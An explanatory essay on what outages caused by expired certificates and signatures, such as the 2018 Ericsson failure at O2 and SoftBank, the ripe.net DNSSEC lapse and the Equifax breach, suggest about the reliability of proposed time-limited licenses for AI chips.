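# Expired-certificate and license-server outages as evidence about time-limited AI chip licenses

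## Certificates, licenses and what it means to fail closed

AI chips are the specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Some proposals for governing AI would make each chip stop computing unless it holds a current digital license, which a regulator would issue and renew. A smuggled or stolen chip would then stop working when its license expired, and a government that found a dangerous AI system in development could withhold further licenses. The same mechanism could also stop an honest owner's chips if the next license failed to arrive.

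Time-limited licenses for AI chips are mostly still proposals, so there is no record of how often they would fail. But phone networks, browsers, consumer devices and data-center software all depend on digital credentials with end dates, and some of them have stopped working when a credential lapsed. In 2018, for example, the British mobile operator O2 had an outage when a certificate expired in its Ericsson equipment. How much we can learn about AI chips from these failures depends on how the credentials work.

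### Signatures, certificates and licenses

A digital signature is a number that accompanies a message and shows who approved it. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that can be shared with anyone. The signer's computer combines the private key with the message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a calculation to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. If even one character of the message has changed, the calculation fails. A valid signature does not show that the message is true, nor does it hide the contents.

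The remaining problem is knowing who owns a public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named party, valid between two dates. The issuer signs and renews the certificate, and the verifier is the software or circuit that checks it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008) defines the internet's standard format. Each certificate contains a serial number, the names of the issuer and the key's owner, the key itself, and the start and end of its validity period. Any verifier can check the signature and dates without contacting the issuer, so certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unsecured storage.

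A phone or browser comes with only a limited number of issuers' keys that it treats as trustworthy from the start. Everything else needs a chain, in which a trusted issuer certifies another issuer, which certifies the website or device in question, sometimes with more links between. Cooper et al. state the conditions formally. In a chain of *n* certificates:

- the trusted issuer signs certificate 1;
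- the subject of each certificate *x* is the issuer of certificate *x* + 1;
- certificate *n* is the one under examination;
- every certificate from 1 to *n* is valid at the time in question.

A chain therefore works only between the latest of its start dates and the earliest of its end dates. A device certificate valid until 2035 stops working in 2027 if its issuer's certificate expires that year and nobody has replaced it. One issuer's certificate may also sit above millions of others, and if nobody renews it in time, they all become invalid at once. The key at the top is a partial exception. It often comes in a certificate that its owner signed for itself, and the standard leaves that certificate out of the chain, so its dates don't limit the chain, though software may add stricter tests.

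An operating license uses the same cryptography for another purpose. It is a signed digital permission that a device or program needs in order to work. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a founding paper of computer security, describes a similar idea called a "capability", an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. Commercial licenses of this kind already exist for chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses that unlock certain functions of a chip they already have.

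When a certificate expires, the software that relies on it may stop, warn the user or carry on, depending on how its developers wrote it. An operating license, by contrast, is meant to make the chip stop working when the license expires.

### Why credentials have end dates

A thief who copies a website's private key can impersonate the site until its certificate expires. Cooper et al. list stolen keys, name changes and departures from an employer as reasons to cancel a certificate early. The standard way to cancel one is a revocation list, a signed and dated list of canceled serial numbers that the issuer publishes every hour, day or week. The verifier has to obtain a recent copy of the list, which offline equipment may be unable to do. An end date inside the credential takes effect without any download.

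Licenses also have end dates for commercial reasons, since a customer who pays for a year gets a license for a year. The right to use a product can also change after a sale, for instance when a chip that a government approved for a buyer in one country turns up in another.

A lost revocation notice lets a user keep running who should have stopped, while a lost renewal stops a user who should have kept running. An issuer that prefers expiry to revocation accepts the second kind of error, usually for good reason, because a thief will try to block revocation notices.

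Certificates do not have to expire on a set date. A manufacturer may want to give a device a certificate that ties its serial number to its key for the device's entire life. The standard lets the issuer set the end date to the last second of the year 9999, which means that the certificate has no well-defined end. An issuer that does this must ensure that no valid chain leads to the certificate once the issuer stops tracking whether it is still good.

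### One check, step by step

Suppose a machine holds a credential that its software must check before running. The check has four steps, and an honest holder can fail at any of them.

1. The verifier reads the credential. The file may be missing, damaged or in a format that the programmers did not foresee. Dates are an old trap: the certificate standard has a short form with a two-digit year, in which 49 means 2049 and 50 means 1950, so an end date in 2050 or later needs a longer form that the software must also understand.

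2. The verifier tests the signature against the issuer's public key and, for a chain, repeats the test at every link. This fails if the issuer has moved to a new key and the device still has only the old one. It also fails if an intermediate certificate is missing.

3. The verifier compares the end date with the current time, or a usage allowance with a meter. The standard treats the current time as an input and offers no way to tell whether the clock is right. A clock that falls back to 1970 after a battery dies puts every modern certificate in the future, before its start date. A slow clock lets an expired certificate through. Meters do not need a calendar, but the count has to survive a power cut.

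4. The equipment proceeds or refuses. Here the certificate standard has little to say. When a check fails, its procedure ends with a failure indication and a reason, and what the program does next is up to whoever wrote it. The programmer must also plan for a check that gives no answer, say because the server with the revocation list is down.

A false expiry occurs when a verifier treats a credential as lapsed although its holder still has the right to operate. A bad clock can cause one, and so can an employee who forgot to renew. In the second case the verifier is working as designed, because the date has passed and nothing in the credential distinguishes a customer whose paperwork is late from a thief whom the issuer wants to cut off. Better code can therefore remove clock and format errors, but preventing false expiries from forgotten renewals takes better administration or a longer grace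 period.

### Closed, open and "safe"

A system fails closed if it refuses to operate when a check fails or cannot finish, and fails open if it operates anyway. Both terms describe the response to one check, so a single program can do both. For example, it might reject every bad signature but continue when a revocation list does not load.

Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) illustrates the choice between failing open and failing closed with access control lists, which record who may use what. If the list fails to load, a system designed for maximum reliability assumes "allow all" and one designed for maximum security assumes "deny all". The book says these principles clearly conflict, and advises each organization to first decide the minimum security it will not give up, then look for ways to keep critical features running. *Fail Open, Fail Closed*, a post in the software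 engineering newsletter The Coder Cafe, describes a service that must approve actions such as restarting a machine, and that rejects the request when it cannot reach one of its critical sources of information. Failing closed is easy to justify in that case because a restart can usually wait, but it is harder to justify for a phone call or a long computation, which often cannot.

A middle ground is "fail-soft", which *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines as shutting down only the affected, non-essential functions. A chip that slowed down instead of halting when it had no license would come close to this.

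"Fail-safe" is easier to misread, because its meaning depends on which outcome is dangerous. When the power fails, a fire door must unlock so that people can escape, while a bank vault must stay locked to prevent theft. *Reliability, Security, and AI Risk*, a set of notes on an information-security textbook, points out that an electronic lock that opens in a power failure lets people out but also lets in anyone who can cut the power. Shirey's glossary records two definitions of "fail-safe" and calls them opposing design alternatives. One preserves security even if that causes damage, and the other protects data, property and life even if that allows a security breach. The glossary therefore says that internet standards documents should not use the word without defining it. The official US entry, NIST's *fail safe*, gives only the meaning that puts life and property first.

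The most influential use of the word in computer security has the opposite meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include "fail-safe defaults", by which they mean that a system should deny access unless somebody has explicitly permitted it. They argue, following a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse a legitimate user, who complains, and someone soon fixes it, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to admit an intruder and may go unnoticed for a long time.

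This is a good argument for the shared computers of 1975, where locking out one user was a nuisance, but it assumes that a wrongful refusal does little harm. If the refusal stops a national phone network, the operators will certainly detect it quickly, but many people will already have lost service. Saltzer and Schroeder count "unauthorized denial of use" among their three categories of security violation, alongside the theft and the alteration of information. Their definition involves an intruder who prevents the use, so it excludes a system that locks out its rightful users through a clerical error, although those users lose just as much. "Denial of service" is the better term if it covers any loss of use by rightful users, whether by accident or by attack.

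### The case against chip licenses on grounds of reliability

An AI chip license would be a signed allowance for one chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes it as a small file containing the chip's identity number, a license number and a quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip accepts the file only if the identity number is its own, the license number is higher than any it has used before, the quantity is reasonable and the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then counts down the cycles as it works. Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second a little under eight days. At zero, the chip halts and looks in its memory for another license. If it finds none, it computes nothing until one arrives, so this design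 deliberately fails closed. O'Gara and colleagues also allow for a version that reduces the chip's capacity instead of halting it.

The reliability argument against such licenses has five premises.

1. Competent organizations let credentials lapse.
2. Where the check fails closed, working equipment stops.
3. Many units stop together.
4. Recovery can be slow.
5. Chip licenses would share these features.

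Therefore chip licenses carry a denial-of-service risk, and anyone who proposes them must count that risk against their benefits.

The word "competent" matters in premise 1 because, if lapses happened only at badly run firms, a supporter of licensing could reply that the companies with the most AI chips will manage their renewals properly. Supporting the premise requires cases from organizations with money and expertise, and some idea of how often lapses happen, which no single famous outage can provide.

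Premise 2 is close to true by definition. The open question is how often real systems fail closed. News reports are a poor guide to that because they cover expired certificates that take down networks, but not those that only produce a warning on somebody's screen.

Premise 3 distinguishes expired credentials from ordinary breakdowns. Disks and power supplies mostly fail one at a time, so operators keep spares. Spares do not help in a common-cause failure, where one fault stops many units at once, because a backup machine with the same expired certificate fails too. Google's engineers warn against letting automation make changes that affect all servers without human supervision. A shared end date is such a change, and whoever scheduled it years in advance may have forgotten it.

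Recovery, the subject of premise 4, lasts until the last affected unit works again. The same book measures recovery this way and advises against placing critical points of failure in components that are hard to control, such as software on customers' own devices. An issuer may need only minutes to sign a new credential but far longer to get it onto every machine, especially if the machines need a valid credential to receive it.

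A rough formula shows how the premises combine. Let *λ* be the number of missed renewals in a year, *p* the share of them that meet a check that fails closed, and *N* the number of chips that each affects. Let *D* be the time from the missed renewal until valid licenses arrive, and *R* the reserve, meaning the operating time a device has left if no new license arrives. The expected loss per year, in chip-days, is then about

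*λ* × *p* × *N* × the average of max(0, *D* − *R*).

Suppose a missed renewal affects 10,000 chips and takes ten days to fix. Chips with eight days in reserve would lose 20,000 chip-days in total, while chips with thirty days in reserve would lose none. The formula treats the factors as independent, which they probably are not, since a fault that affects many chips may get faster attention or may overwhelm the people repairing it. Still, it suggests that the length of the reserve could matter more than how often issuers make mistakes.

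Most of the dispute is likely to be about premise 5, because the evidence for the other four comes from different technology. Chip licenses resemble the systems that have failed in some ways: they are signed, many devices depend on one issuer, and a device stops working when its license runs out. But Petrie's chips count cycles rather than calendar time, so their licenses need not all run out at once, and the chips could store several licenses in advance. Unlike a telecom supplier, a regulator might also withhold renewals deliberately, and the issuer would be an obvious target for an attacker who wanted to stop a rival's chips. Even someone who accepts all five premises can favor licensing if the expected loss is small compared with the harm that unlicensed chips could do.

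## The 2018 Ericsson certificate expiry at O2 and SoftBank

At 4:30 a.m. British time on December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to mobile operators in several countries. O2's customers in Britain lost mobile data, and the last of them got it back after 3 a.m. the next day. In Japan, SoftBank's 4G network failed nine minutes after the expiry.

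The main account of the British outage is *O2 network outage* (2019), in which Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, explains why it closed its investigation without finding that O2 had broken the law. The Japanese records are more technical and describe how the expired certificate stopped the equipment.

O2 had 25 million direct customers. At the end of 2018, it counted 32.6 million connections, including customers of companies such as Tesco Mobile and giffgaff that sell service over its network (O2, 2019).

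### What the software does

The software, SGSN-MME (Serving GPRS Support Node and Mobility Management Entity), runs in the core network, the central equipment that the radio masts connect to. The SGSN part handles data for 2G and 3G phones, and the MME part handles 4G. When someone turns on a phone, the software checks that the phone belongs to a subscriber, records roughly where it is and arranges a path for its data. It repeats part of this work as the phone moves. If the software is down, even a phone next to a working mast can be unable to reach the internet.

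Ordinary calls on 2G and 3G pass through different switches, so the fault did not stop them directly, but callers still had problems. Tech Monitor (2018) quoted O2 telling customers that high demand was causing trouble with voice calls. In Japan, phones that had lost 4G switched to the 3G network and congested it. Other services that relied on O2's and SoftBank's networks also failed, including live arrival times at London bus stops and some QR-code payments in Japan.

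### How an expired certificate stopped the switches

The certificate was hardcoded into the software. An operator normally obtains a certificate from an issuer, installs it and can look up its end date. In slides for Japan's communications ministry in January 2019, SoftBank said the end date was already embedded when Ericsson shipped the software, and that SoftBank had no way to see it. O2 did not know about the certificate either.

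The certificate belonged to a TLS connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and it can also protect links between machines, or between parts of one machine, that no customer ever sees. Two risk researchers at Cambridge, Daffron and Quantrill, in *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage*, guessed the day after the outage that TLS was involved. SoftBank's slides confirm it and give the sequence:

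1. A health-monitoring function in the switch used TLS to check on other functions, such as the management of user data.
2. When the certificate expired, the monitoring function could no longer make those checks.
3. The system interpreted this as a fault in the switch and restarted it.

The switch apparently restarted only because it could not confirm that it was healthy. Restarting clears many software faults, but the certificate was still expired afterward. SoftBank did not say whether its switches restarted repeatedly, but service stayed down until engineers replaced the software.

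Some press reports, including ITPro's *O2 outage*, blamed expired software licenses rather than an expired certificate. The difference matters here because nothing in the official accounts suggests that this certificate, unlike an operating license, was meant to stop the equipment when it expired. The certificate came with an extra feature, which SoftBank said was added at another party's request, according to the minutes of a ministry review panel, *Telecommunications Accident Review Panel (6th Meeting), Summary of Proceedings* (2019). The previous version of the software had no such certificate.

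One member of the panel argued that the end date had been unnecessary. No outside authority had issued the certificate, so it did not need a short life, and a later date would have avoided the failure. The member guessed that the engineer who created it had not thought about the matter. The technical point is sound, and the certificate standard even allows an end date in the year 9999, as the previous section explained.

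Ericsson does not appear to have published a full explanation. Its *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), issued on the day of the outage, gave an expired certificate as the "main issue" and said that a complete analysis was still in progress. It is not publicly known who asked for the feature, who chose the end date, or why the developers made the switch restart when it could have logged an error and kept working. SoftBank began a review with the developer so that the switch would restart only for faults that threaten stable service, and would issue a warning and keep running for other faults.

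### Why SoftBank recovered sooner than O2

Every copy of the software had the same expiry date, so they all expired at once. SoftBank wrote in *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) that Ericsson had told it of simultaneous failures at operators in 11 countries. Ericsson's own statement mentioned only "multiple countries" and two versions of the software. Telstra, an Ericsson customer in Australia, told iTnews that the problem had not reached its network (*Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*).

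SoftBank's switches were in Tokyo and Osaka, and the two centers were meant to back each other up, but all the switches ran the same software version and all of them failed. Having two centers also slowed the diagnosis. Because both had gone down together, the engineers looked for a shared cause and suspected the transmission links between them, where staff had also been working that day. They spent about 20 minutes disconnecting some of the transmission equipment, but this had no effect. Base stations across the country were also sending alarms, so the alarms alone did not show that the switches were at fault.

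Meanwhile, Ericsson told SoftBank that operators abroad had the same problem, and then that only one version of the software was involved. Before anyone had confirmed the cause, SoftBank decided to go back to the previous version. At a second ministry meeting, a SoftBank representative said that restoring service had taken priority over finding the cause (*IP Network Facilities Committee (45th Meeting), Summary of Proceedings*, 2019).

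O2's major incident team was at work by 4:50 a.m., 20 minutes after the failure, and was soon in contact with Ericsson. It still took around 12 hours to identify a working fix, which Ofcom says was because the cause was unusual.

| | O2 | SoftBank |
|---|---|---|
| Outage began (British time) | 4:30 a.m. | 4:39 a.m. |
| Repair found or begun | Fix identified after about 12 hours | Software replacement begun after 2 hours 43 minutes |
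| First large restoration | 2G and 3G data, after 17 hours | Western Japan, after 3 hours 56 minutes |
| All services restored | After 22 hours 42 minutes | After 4 hours 25 minutes |
| Customers affected | 25 million direct customers, plus those of partner companies | About 30.6 million lines |

SoftBank's network was therefore fully back shortly after 9 a.m. British time, about seven hours before O2 had a working fix for a failure in the same supplier's product. Ofcom does not explain the gap. O2 may have had no older version ready to install. SoftBank had been running the faulty version for only nine months and kept several past versions on a backup server. Hiroshi Esaki, a member of the ministry's committee, praised SoftBank for keeping them and said he had heard that others had not. He did not name the others, so his remark is at most a reason to check whether O2 was among them.

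After finding the fix, O2 needed almost 11 more hours to restore full service, because it brought the network back in phases. Phones that lose their connection keep trying to reconnect, so if O2 had reopened the whole network at once, millions of phones would have sent requests to the newly repaired switches at the same time. Ofcom accepted that a gradual return was necessary to avoid congestion, overload and possibly further failures. O2 had 2G and 3G data working by 9:30 p.m., began to restore 4G at 11:30 p.m. and finished at 3:12 a.m. Some calls and texts were disrupted during the restoration.

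Recovery time, one of the factors in the previous section's loss formula, made a large difference here. SoftBank had more lines down than O2 had direct customers, but O2's outage lasted longer. At 22.7 hours for 25 million customers, it came to about 570 million customer-hours, compared with 135 million for SoftBank. Both totals are upper limits, because many people were asleep or on Wi-Fi, and O2 restored 2G and 3G data before 4G.

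### What the outage cost the companies

O2 gave its customers credits, including an extra 10 percent for pay-as-you-go customers when they topped up, and sought money from Ericsson. ITPro reported speculation about a claim of up to £100 million, and Ericsson declined to comment on it. McCaskill (2018), in *O2 to seek compensation from Ericsson over UK outage*, relayed a newspaper report that Ericsson had set cash aside for compensation. Neither company appears to have disclosed what, if anything, Ericsson paid.

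There is little sign that customers left O2 in large numbers. The share of contract customers leaving was 1.0 percent in both the last quarter of 2018 and the year as a whole. This is weak evidence, because the quarter ended less than four weeks after the outage and many customers were presumably tied to contracts. The Japanese official records show that SoftBank received 21,146 inquiries from individual customers by December 19, but they don't give the number of cancellations.

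SoftBank's shares also began trading on December 19, and they fell by more than 14 percent that day. Oman Observer's *SoftBank telco flops on market debut after record IPO* (2018) gave both the outage and worries about SoftBank's use of Huawei equipment as reasons, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed. SoftBank did not abandon Ericsson, which announced a new agreement in March 2026 to expand and modernize SoftBank's core network (Ericsson, 2026).

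### Could O2 have prevented it?

British law requires an operator to take all appropriate steps to protect the availability of its network, so far as possible. Under Ofcom's guidance, an operator keeps this duty even when it outsources work, so Ofcom had to decide whether O2 had supervised Ericsson properly.

Ofcom decided that O2 had taken sufficient precautions. The contract with Ericsson set conditions for testing and accepting software, O2's test procedures were robust, and named people were responsible for identifying risks. But nobody had told O2 about the hardcoded certificate, and the acceptance tests were not designed to find that kind of mistake. Ofcom concluded that further precautions would not have been "technically and/or commercially feasible".

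The technical half of that conclusion is hard to accept, because an engineer can set a test machine's clock to a future date and see whether the software still runs. SoftBank began requiring this in its laboratory tests on December 10, four days after the outage. Its earlier tests had covered new functions, existing functions and performance under load. The finding makes more sense given that Ofcom also considered the state of the art in the industry. O2 had no reason to suspect a hidden end date, and the test does not seem to have been normal practice.

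Members of the Japanese committee warned against expecting too much from future-date tests. Its chair, Hitoshi Aida, pointed out that someone could plant a fault to trigger at any moment, which moving the clock forward would not reliably reveal. An expired certificate is easier to catch because it stays expired. A single test with the clock set to the equipment's planned retirement date should expose any earlier expiry date, as long as the test uses the function that depends on the certificate.

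An operator can also ask its supplier. Ofcom now expects operators to seek specific assurances about how suppliers manage certificates, and it asks operators about expiry dates in a regular review of their security. But the supplier may not know about every expiry date. According to the *Report on Telecommunications Accidents in Fiscal Year 2018* by Japan's Telecommunications Accident Review Panel, only a subcontractor of the equipment vendor could view the certificate, not the vendor itself. If O2 had asked Ericsson in 2017 whether the software contained any hidden end dates, Ericsson might have said no in good faith.

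Still, the information could be obtained. Ericsson had checked SoftBank's most important equipment for other certificates of this kind by December 11, and the rest by December 27. This took three weeks, with Ericsson under great pressure. A large customer could probably have insisted on the same check earlier if it had known to ask.

Japan turned these lessons into recommended standards in July 2019. Under the standards, an operator's contract for important switching software should prohibit hardcoded certificates with expiry dates, so that the operator can look up the dates at any time. The operator should also keep several past versions of the software. The accompanying guidance recommends checking expiry dates when software is installed and testing the software with a future date.

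SoftBank also added switches from a second vendor and finished installing them in June 2019. It planned to keep them on standby, because running two vendors' products side by side can cause problems. Some committee members were wary even of standby switches, since a more complicated network brings new risks.

Japan's communications ministry was sterner with SoftBank than Ofcom was with O2, although SoftBank had known no more about the certificate than O2 had. In a letter of January 23, 2019, *Appropriate Response to and Reporting of Telecommunications Accidents (Guidance)*, the ministry noted that this was SoftBank's third serious accident in a year. It told the company to improve its coordination with suppliers and its announcements to customers, and to share what it had learned with other operators. Most of these instructions concern how to handle an outage, which is where a supplier's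 customer, such as SoftBank, has the most control. Once the certificate had expired, having the old software at hand was more useful to SoftBank than any assurance about the new version.

O2 is a useful case for the argument that competent organizations let credentials lapse. Ofcom examined the company and found its risk management appropriate, so careless administration at O2 does not explain the outage. The case is complicated, however, because O2 had no renewal to carry out and the error was in Ericsson's product. Ofcom's investigation concerned O2's legal duties and does not settle how well Ericsson managed its certificates in general.

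### Whether the certificate was the "root cause"

Tom Limoncelli, a system administrator who writes about the trade, objected to the standard explanation within weeks. In *Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?* (2018), he lists other possible causes, such as nobody monitoring the expiry date or the vendor failing to document the maintenance its product needed. He concludes that every outage has contributing factors rather than a single root cause.

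The records that came out later mostly support this. At least four things had to go wrong for O2 or SoftBank to lose service as they did. The certificate was set to expire within the software's working life. The certificate was also hardcoded, so the operators could not see its expiry date or replace it. No test covered dates after the expiry. And the switch restarted when its monitoring failed. A different decision at any of these points would probably have prevented the outage, or at least given the operators a chance to prevent it. How long the outage lasted also depended on other factors, such as whether an operator had kept its old software.

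Several of Limoncelli's suggestions fit less well because they concern renewals that are too complex, too rare or too manual, but O2 had no renewal procedure for a certificate it did not know existed. The list also leaves out the restart, which was not public knowledge in December 2018 and may be the most important factor. If the switch had logged a warning and kept running, the certificate could have expired without any customer noticing.

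Only the certificate's end date explains why the switches failed when they did, and why operators in so many countries lost service at the same moment. The other weaknesses had been present at SoftBank for nine months without causing an outage.

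## When an expired credential stops a system and when it does not

Expiry alone has no effect on a system. The data in a certificate does not change when it expires, and the key it describes still works. Ericsson's switches went down only because of how their software responded to a failed check.

The importance of premise 2 of the reliability argument therefore depends on how often real systems fail closed, and practice varies widely. For example, two systems that the whole internet relies on both use signatures that expire, but they respond to an expired signature in nearly opposite ways.

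### Domain names

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as ripe.net into the numerical addresses that computers use. A phone or laptop sends its query to a resolver, a server that finds the answer and keeps a copy for a while. DNSSEC is an extension in which the owner of a domain signs its records so that nobody can forge them in transit. These signatures expire, and a resolver that checks DNSSEC must reject a record whose signature has lapsed, so the user gets an error instead of an address.

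This happened on November 1, 2023, to RIPE NCC, the organization that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. *post-mortem for ripe.net DNSSEC problem on 1 November 2023* (De Weerd, 2023) traces the failure to a typing error. RIPE NCC's signatures lasted 14 days, and its software normally replaced them after seven. On October 25, somebody added a record that resolvers could store for ten days instead of one. Resolvers might then have kept a copy after its signature expired, so the software reported an error and stopped renewing signatures, except on new or changed records.

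RIPE NCC's monitoring missed the problem because it checked a record that was still getting fresh signatures. At 10:45 UTC on November 1, the signatures on 11,026 of ripe.net's 11,389 records expired, and most of RIPE NCC's services became unreachable, including its internal chat. Its status page ran on separate equipment, but its address also ended in ripe.net, so users could not reach it either. At 11:27, with the signatures still expired, staff turned off DNSSEC checking on their own resolvers to get back into their systems. New signatures were in place by 12:15, and most users then regained access.

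The case fits the loss formula in the first section. RIPE NCC had a reserve of about seven days, and the time from the first missed renewal to the repair was about 90 minutes longer, so the formula correctly gives a loss of about 90 minutes. But nobody knew about the problem until the reserve ran out. With a reserve of thirty days, staff would probably have discovered it on day thirty, and the outage would have been just as long. A longer reserve helps only if a missed renewal sets off an alarm that somebody sees.

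### Exemptions by hand

A much larger DNSSEC failure began at about 19:30 UTC on May 5, 2026, when DENIC, the operator of Germany's .de domain, published faulty signatures during a scheduled key change. Nothing had expired, but resolvers reject a faulty signature just as they reject an expired one. Every name under .de was at risk, however carefully its owner had managed it. *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, by Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, describes how the outage affected Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1. Errors rose over the first three hours as the resolver's stored answers timed out and it fetched new ones with faulty signatures.

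*DNSSEC Negative Trust Anchors* (Ebersman, 2015) defines an exemption that resolver operators can use to get around such failures. It makes a resolver treat a domain as if it had never been signed. Cloudflare had not built this feature, but at 22:17 it ended the errors for its users with another setting that had the same effect. Until it restored checking, an attacker could have sent those users to a forged .de address. Neuteboom and colleagues defend the decision by arguing that the fault was public and confirmed, so further refusals added no security.

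Two months later, the operator of Albania's .al domain made a mistake while changing keys. Cloudflare tried to contact the operator, but the contact addresses were also under .al and so were unreachable. After about three hours, Cloudflare exempted the domain from the check. Two hours after that, the operator restored service for everyone by withdrawing .al from DNSSEC, which removed the check that had failed closed. The domain was still unsigned when Cloudflare published its account.

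Exemptions also used to be invisible, because an unchecked answer looked the same as a verified one. During the Albanian outage, Cloudflare marked each answer for the first time with a code showing that an exemption was in force.

### Internet routes

The internet consists of many thousands of networks, and each announces to its neighbors which addresses it can deliver traffic to. A network that announces somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can attract traffic meant for them. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) guards against this. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce them, and the record has an end date.

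*BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra and colleagues, 2013) sorts announced routes into three classes:

- valid, if a current record covers the addresses and matches the announcement;
- invalid, if at least one record covers the addresses but none matches;
- not found, if no record covers the addresses.

Networks that use RPKI for filtering normally drop invalid routes and accept those classed as "not found". When a record expires, networks stop checking routes against it. Its route usually moves from valid to not found, and traffic continues. The address holder loses protection against false announcements and may not notice.

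The designers chose this leniency because networks joined RPKI gradually, and a rule against unrecorded routes would have cut off everyone who had not joined yet. Bush (2014), in *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure*, therefore advises operators to keep using such routes for a long time. DNSSEC also spread gradually, but the parent domain's records show whether a domain below it is signed, so a resolver can distinguish a domain that never used signatures from one whose signatures should be there. An RPKI verifier that finds no record has no way to determine whether one ever existed.

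Even in RPKI, an expired record can sometimes stop traffic. Suppose an internet provider has a record for a large block of addresses, and a customer has a separate record for a small part of that block, which the customer announces from its own network. If the customer's record expires, the provider's record still covers those addresses but names a different network. The customer's route becomes invalid, and networks that filter out invalid routes will drop it. The effect of a lapse can therefore depend on other parties' records as well as on the verifier.

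### What failing open cost Equifax

In 2017, attackers stole personal data on more than 145 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau. Equifax had a device that decrypted traffic to and from its online dispute portal so that security tools could examine it, but the device's certificate had expired. A staff report for the House Oversight Committee, quoted in *Chain of causality in Equifax breach (expired certificates disabling IPS capabilities)*, found that the device's default setting let traffic through even with an expired certificate. That traffic stayed encrypted, so the security tools could not examine it.

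The attackers began extracting data on May 13, 2017, and remained undetected for about 76 days, according to *Data Protection*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office. They sent around 9,000 database queries and removed the results in small amounts over encrypted connections. After an administrator replaced the certificate on July 29, inspection resumed and the administrator recognized signs of an intrusion.

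The two reports differ on when the certificate expired. GAO puts the expiry about 10 months before the breach. The House report dates it to January 31, 2016, and says that Equifax could not see the traffic for 19 months. The breach was discovered just under 18 months after that date, so the House report may have counted both January 2016 and July 2017 as whole months.

The reports disagree partly because GAO counts up to the start of the breach and the House report counts up to its discovery. This does not explain the whole difference, since adding the two and a half months of the attack to GAO's figure gives only about a year. The House date is probably better, because it is exact and comes from documents, while GAO relied on what Equifax officials told it. The two reports may also refer to different certificates. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information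 on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) counts more than 300 expired certificates at Equifax, including 79 for monitoring important domains.

The attackers got in through a known flaw in the portal's software that Equifax had failed to fix, not through the expired certificate. Working inspection might not have caught them on the first day, but Equifax discovered the attack soon after renewing the certificate, which suggests that inspection would have shortened the attack considerably.

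If the device had failed closed, the portal would have gone offline the day the certificate expired. Consumers would have complained, and somebody would presumably have renewed the certificate soon. Saltzer and Schroeder had this situation in mind when they argued that wrongful refusals get noticed and fixed. A day without the dispute portal would have done little harm compared with the breach.

The 300 certificates are also an example of the lapses that news reports of outages leave out. They expired at a large company that kept operating, and the public learned of them only because of a theft and a 14-month congressional investigation.

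### Secure Boot in 2026

Secure Boot stops malicious software from taking over a computer before Windows starts. The firmware, the built-in software that runs first, checks the signature on each program involved in starting the machine. Windows PCs around the world have relied on Microsoft certificates from 2011 for this check. According to Notebookcheck, these expired on June 24, June 27 and October 19, 2026. The arrangement resembles the one behind the Ericsson failure, but on a far larger scale, because a huge number of machines shared one supplier's expiry dates.

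Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) said in February that a computer without the replacement Secure Boot certificates would start normally, run its usual programs and install ordinary Windows updates. After the last expiry date had passed, Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported that computers without the new certificates were still starting.

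These computers can no longer install updates to the program that loads Windows, fixes for newly discovered flaws in the startup process, or new entries on the list of software that the firmware must refuse. Some components from other companies may also fail to update. The owner sees no difference at first, but the machine becomes easier to attack as new flaws are found.

Secure Boot certificates still matter for signing new software, but the firmware does not normally compare their dates with the clock. *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* (McIntyre 2026), written by a member of Debian's Secure Boot team, explains that the Secure Boot specification expects firmware to ignore the dates and check only the signatures. One practical reason is that a computer should still start after its clock battery dies. Some manufacturers' firmware may check the dates anyway.

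The replacement Secure Boot certificates caused more trouble than the expiry of the old ones. In July 2026, Microsoft stopped sending the replacements to certain PCs because firmware faults could prevent those machines from starting, according to WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026). Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, reported that some older devices might be unable to install the new certificate.

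Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) describes another way a computer can fail to start. If Windows has already switched to a startup program signed under the 2023 certificate, and the owner then resets the firmware to factory settings that do not include that certificate, Secure Boot blocks the program until the owner restores the certificate from a USB drive. The firmware therefore blocks startup when a certificate is missing, even though it allows startup when one has expired.

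A certificate that Windows Update relies on is due for replacement in 2027. WindowsForum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026) says that supported devices that get their updates directly need certain patches by May 17 or June 19, 2027, or they may lose access to Windows Update. *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the same warning. A PC with expired Secure Boot certificates can still download new ones, but a PC that misses the 2027 deadline could lose the service it needs to download a fix.

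### Apple's slow server

A program can also block its users even though its designers meant it to fail open. On November 12, 2020, many Mac owners' applications opened very slowly or not at all, although nothing had expired. When a user opens an application, macOS may check with an Apple server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. If the Mac has no internet connection, the check fails at once and the application opens anyway.

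That day the server was reachable but very slow. Jeffrey Paul, in *Your Computer Isn't Yours* (2020), explains that the slow response did not trigger the code for skipping a failed check, so connected Macs waited. Users who disconnected from the internet, or blocked the server's address, could open their applications normally.

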